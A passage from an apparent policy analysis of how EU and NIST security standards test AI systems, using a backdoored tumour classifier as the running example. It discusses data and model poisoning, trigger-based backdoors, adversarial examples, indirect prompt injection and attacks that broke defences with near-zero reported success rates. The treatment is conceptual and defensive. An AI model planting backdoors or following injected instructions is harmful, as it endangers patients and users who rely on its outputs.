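This model would fail a standard that allowed at most 5% but pass one that allowed 25%. With a 25% limit for tumours, an intruder in the archive could hide up to a quarter of the tumours that the classifier would otherwise find. These figures come from photographs, and scans may be easier or harder to protect. Still, the figures suggest that it may be impossible for an accurate model to meet a limit strict enough to reassure a hospital.

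A threshold also needs a sample size. To show with 95% confidence that an attack works on at most 5% of tumour scans, a tester must try it on 59 randomly chosen scans and have it fail on every one, since $0.95^{59}\approx0.048$. If the standard allows the attack to succeed once, the tester needs 93 scans.

Testing the whole system may be more productive than testing the model alone. If the archive stores a cryptographic hash of every scan and the software checks it before the classifier runs, the software will detect a change to even one pixel. An assessor can alter some scans and confirm that the software rejects all of them. The hash check can't detect changes made before the archive computes the hash, so the assessor also has to find out who can access the scans before then.

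The Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the supplier tested it, so the hospital should at least receive some figures. Without a common test method, though, it can't compare figures from two suppliers. One supplier may have tested changes of 1/255 with an old attack, and the other changes of 4/255 with an adaptive attack.

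### Gaps, attack by attack

Under the AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Suppliers of medical devices report physical harm under the existing medical-device rules instead. In December 2025, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* from ETUC, a European trade union confederation, mentioned that the Commission was preparing guidance on reporting these incidents.

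CEN and CENELEC's draft defines a cybersecurity incident more broadly, as any event that compromises or could compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the classifier's supplier found the bright-square backdoor before it harmed anyone, that would be an incident under the draft's definition, but probably not a serious incident that the Act requires the supplier to report. Other companies that bought training scans from the same source might never hear about it.

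In the table, "draft" means prEN 18282, and "Gap" marks a point that no law or published standard settles.

| Attack | Agreed definition | Test method | Pass threshold | Evidence required | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, including backdoors | Partial: NIST means training data, while the draft adds data read in use | Draft has a clause on poisoning resistance. Gap: no reliable test for an unknown trigger | Gap | AI Act: origin of the training data, and how the supplier selected and cleaned them | AI Act: serious incidents only |
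| Model poisoning | Partial: the AI Act mentions only pre-trained components | Gap: a signature shows that a file is unchanged, not that it is harmless | Gap | AI Act: which pre-trained components the supplier used and how | AI Act: serious incidents only |
| Adversarial examples | Partial: no agreed size for a "small" change | ISO/IEC 24029 for neural networks; draft has a clause on adversarial testing | Gap | AI Act: dated and signed test reports | AI Act: serious incidents only; medical-device rules for harm to patients |
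| Indirect prompt injection | NIST and the draft largely agree, but Article 15 doesn't mention it | Gap: public benchmarks exist, but no published standard | Gap | Gap for assistants that are not high-risk | Gap: outside the US definition of a control incident |
| Training-data extraction and membership inference | Partial: "privacy compromise" for NIST, "confidentiality attack" in the EU | Draft has a clause on confidentiality testing; auditors can check a claimed $\varepsilon$ | Gap: the EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", and NIST no maximum $\varepsilon$ | AI Act: security measures; GDPR: records that support a claim of anonymity | GDPR: normally within 72 hours if personal data leaked |

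The evidence column is the fullest because the AI Act requires detailed technical documentation. This documentation can show that a supplier looked for poisoned data, but the supplier may have missed a backdoor, in which case the regulator would have complete documentation for a compromised model.

### Thresholds, process or monitoring

The threshold column is empty partly by choice. Galisai (2026), in a white paper on the AI Act's standards, proposes that general standards set the process and the form of the evidence, while separate profiles for each sector set thresholds and acceptance criteria. The reason is that an AI system is usually one component of a larger system of people and technology. For example, a hospital can tolerate more errors from a classifier if a radiologist also reads every scan.

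The draft from CEN and CENELEC is more general, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes it as not specific to any sector. CEN and CENELEC leave suppliers some freedom because, they say, security techniques are still evolving and aren't equally mature or available for every type of system. This is a fair objection to a single threshold for every system. For example, no known training method stops every attack that gets a language model to follow hidden instructions, so a threshold of zero successful attacks would ban all such models.

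Sector profiles would avoid that problem, but writing one for each sector would add to the work, and the general standards have already missed two deadlines. Galisai also lists immature evaluation practices as one of the difficulties of standardising AI, which is a reason to be cautious about setting thresholds in any sector now.

Broken defences show the danger of relying on process alone. Nasr and colleagues broke language-model defences even though most of the developers had tested them and reported attack success rates near zero. A process standard would have caught the problem only if it had strict rules about how strong the tests must be.

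NIST focuses more on the period after deployment. It recommends constant monitoring and updating, which suits systems that new attacks can defeat at any time.

Monitoring has two limits. The hospital has to decide whether to buy the classifier before there is anything to monitor, and some attacks leave little to detect. An insurer's membership query looks much like a clinic's query, and the damage is done once the model has answered. The AI Act requires suppliers to show compliance before selling a high-risk system and then to monitor it in use. Combining the two seems right because they catch different failures.

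### Would a standard now freeze weak methods?

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work on AI standards. They can skip the final vote on a draft if the national bodies approve it at the enquiry stage. CEN and CENELEC (2025) say they will in that case address comments from the enquiry in the next version, which the committee will begin preparing immediately after publication. They call the step exceptional and temporary.

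The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Critics also object to the smaller drafting group. Supporters reply that the approach balances urgency with transparency because it keeps the public enquiry.

On 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness in how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). DIN charges at least €149.80 for the English version of the draft cybersecurity standard.

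The fast track could give legal effect to a weak test. If a reviewer pointed out during the enquiry that a test was too easy, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard anyway and fix the test in the next version. Once the Commission had cited the first version, suppliers could rely on it until the Commission replaced the citation. That could take years, as the first round of these standards already has. Most of the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 could have passed a standard that specified the attacks in common use before that year.

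Waiting also causes a problem, since suppliers without a standard choose their own tests. A standard can reduce both problems by specifying the attacker instead of the attack. For example, it could require that someone independent of the supplier designs the attack, with full knowledge of the defence and a minimum amount of time and number of queries. That requirement would stay useful as attacks improve. Fixed attacks could still serve as an easy first check, because if an old, public attack succeeds, no further test is needed to show that the model is vulnerable.
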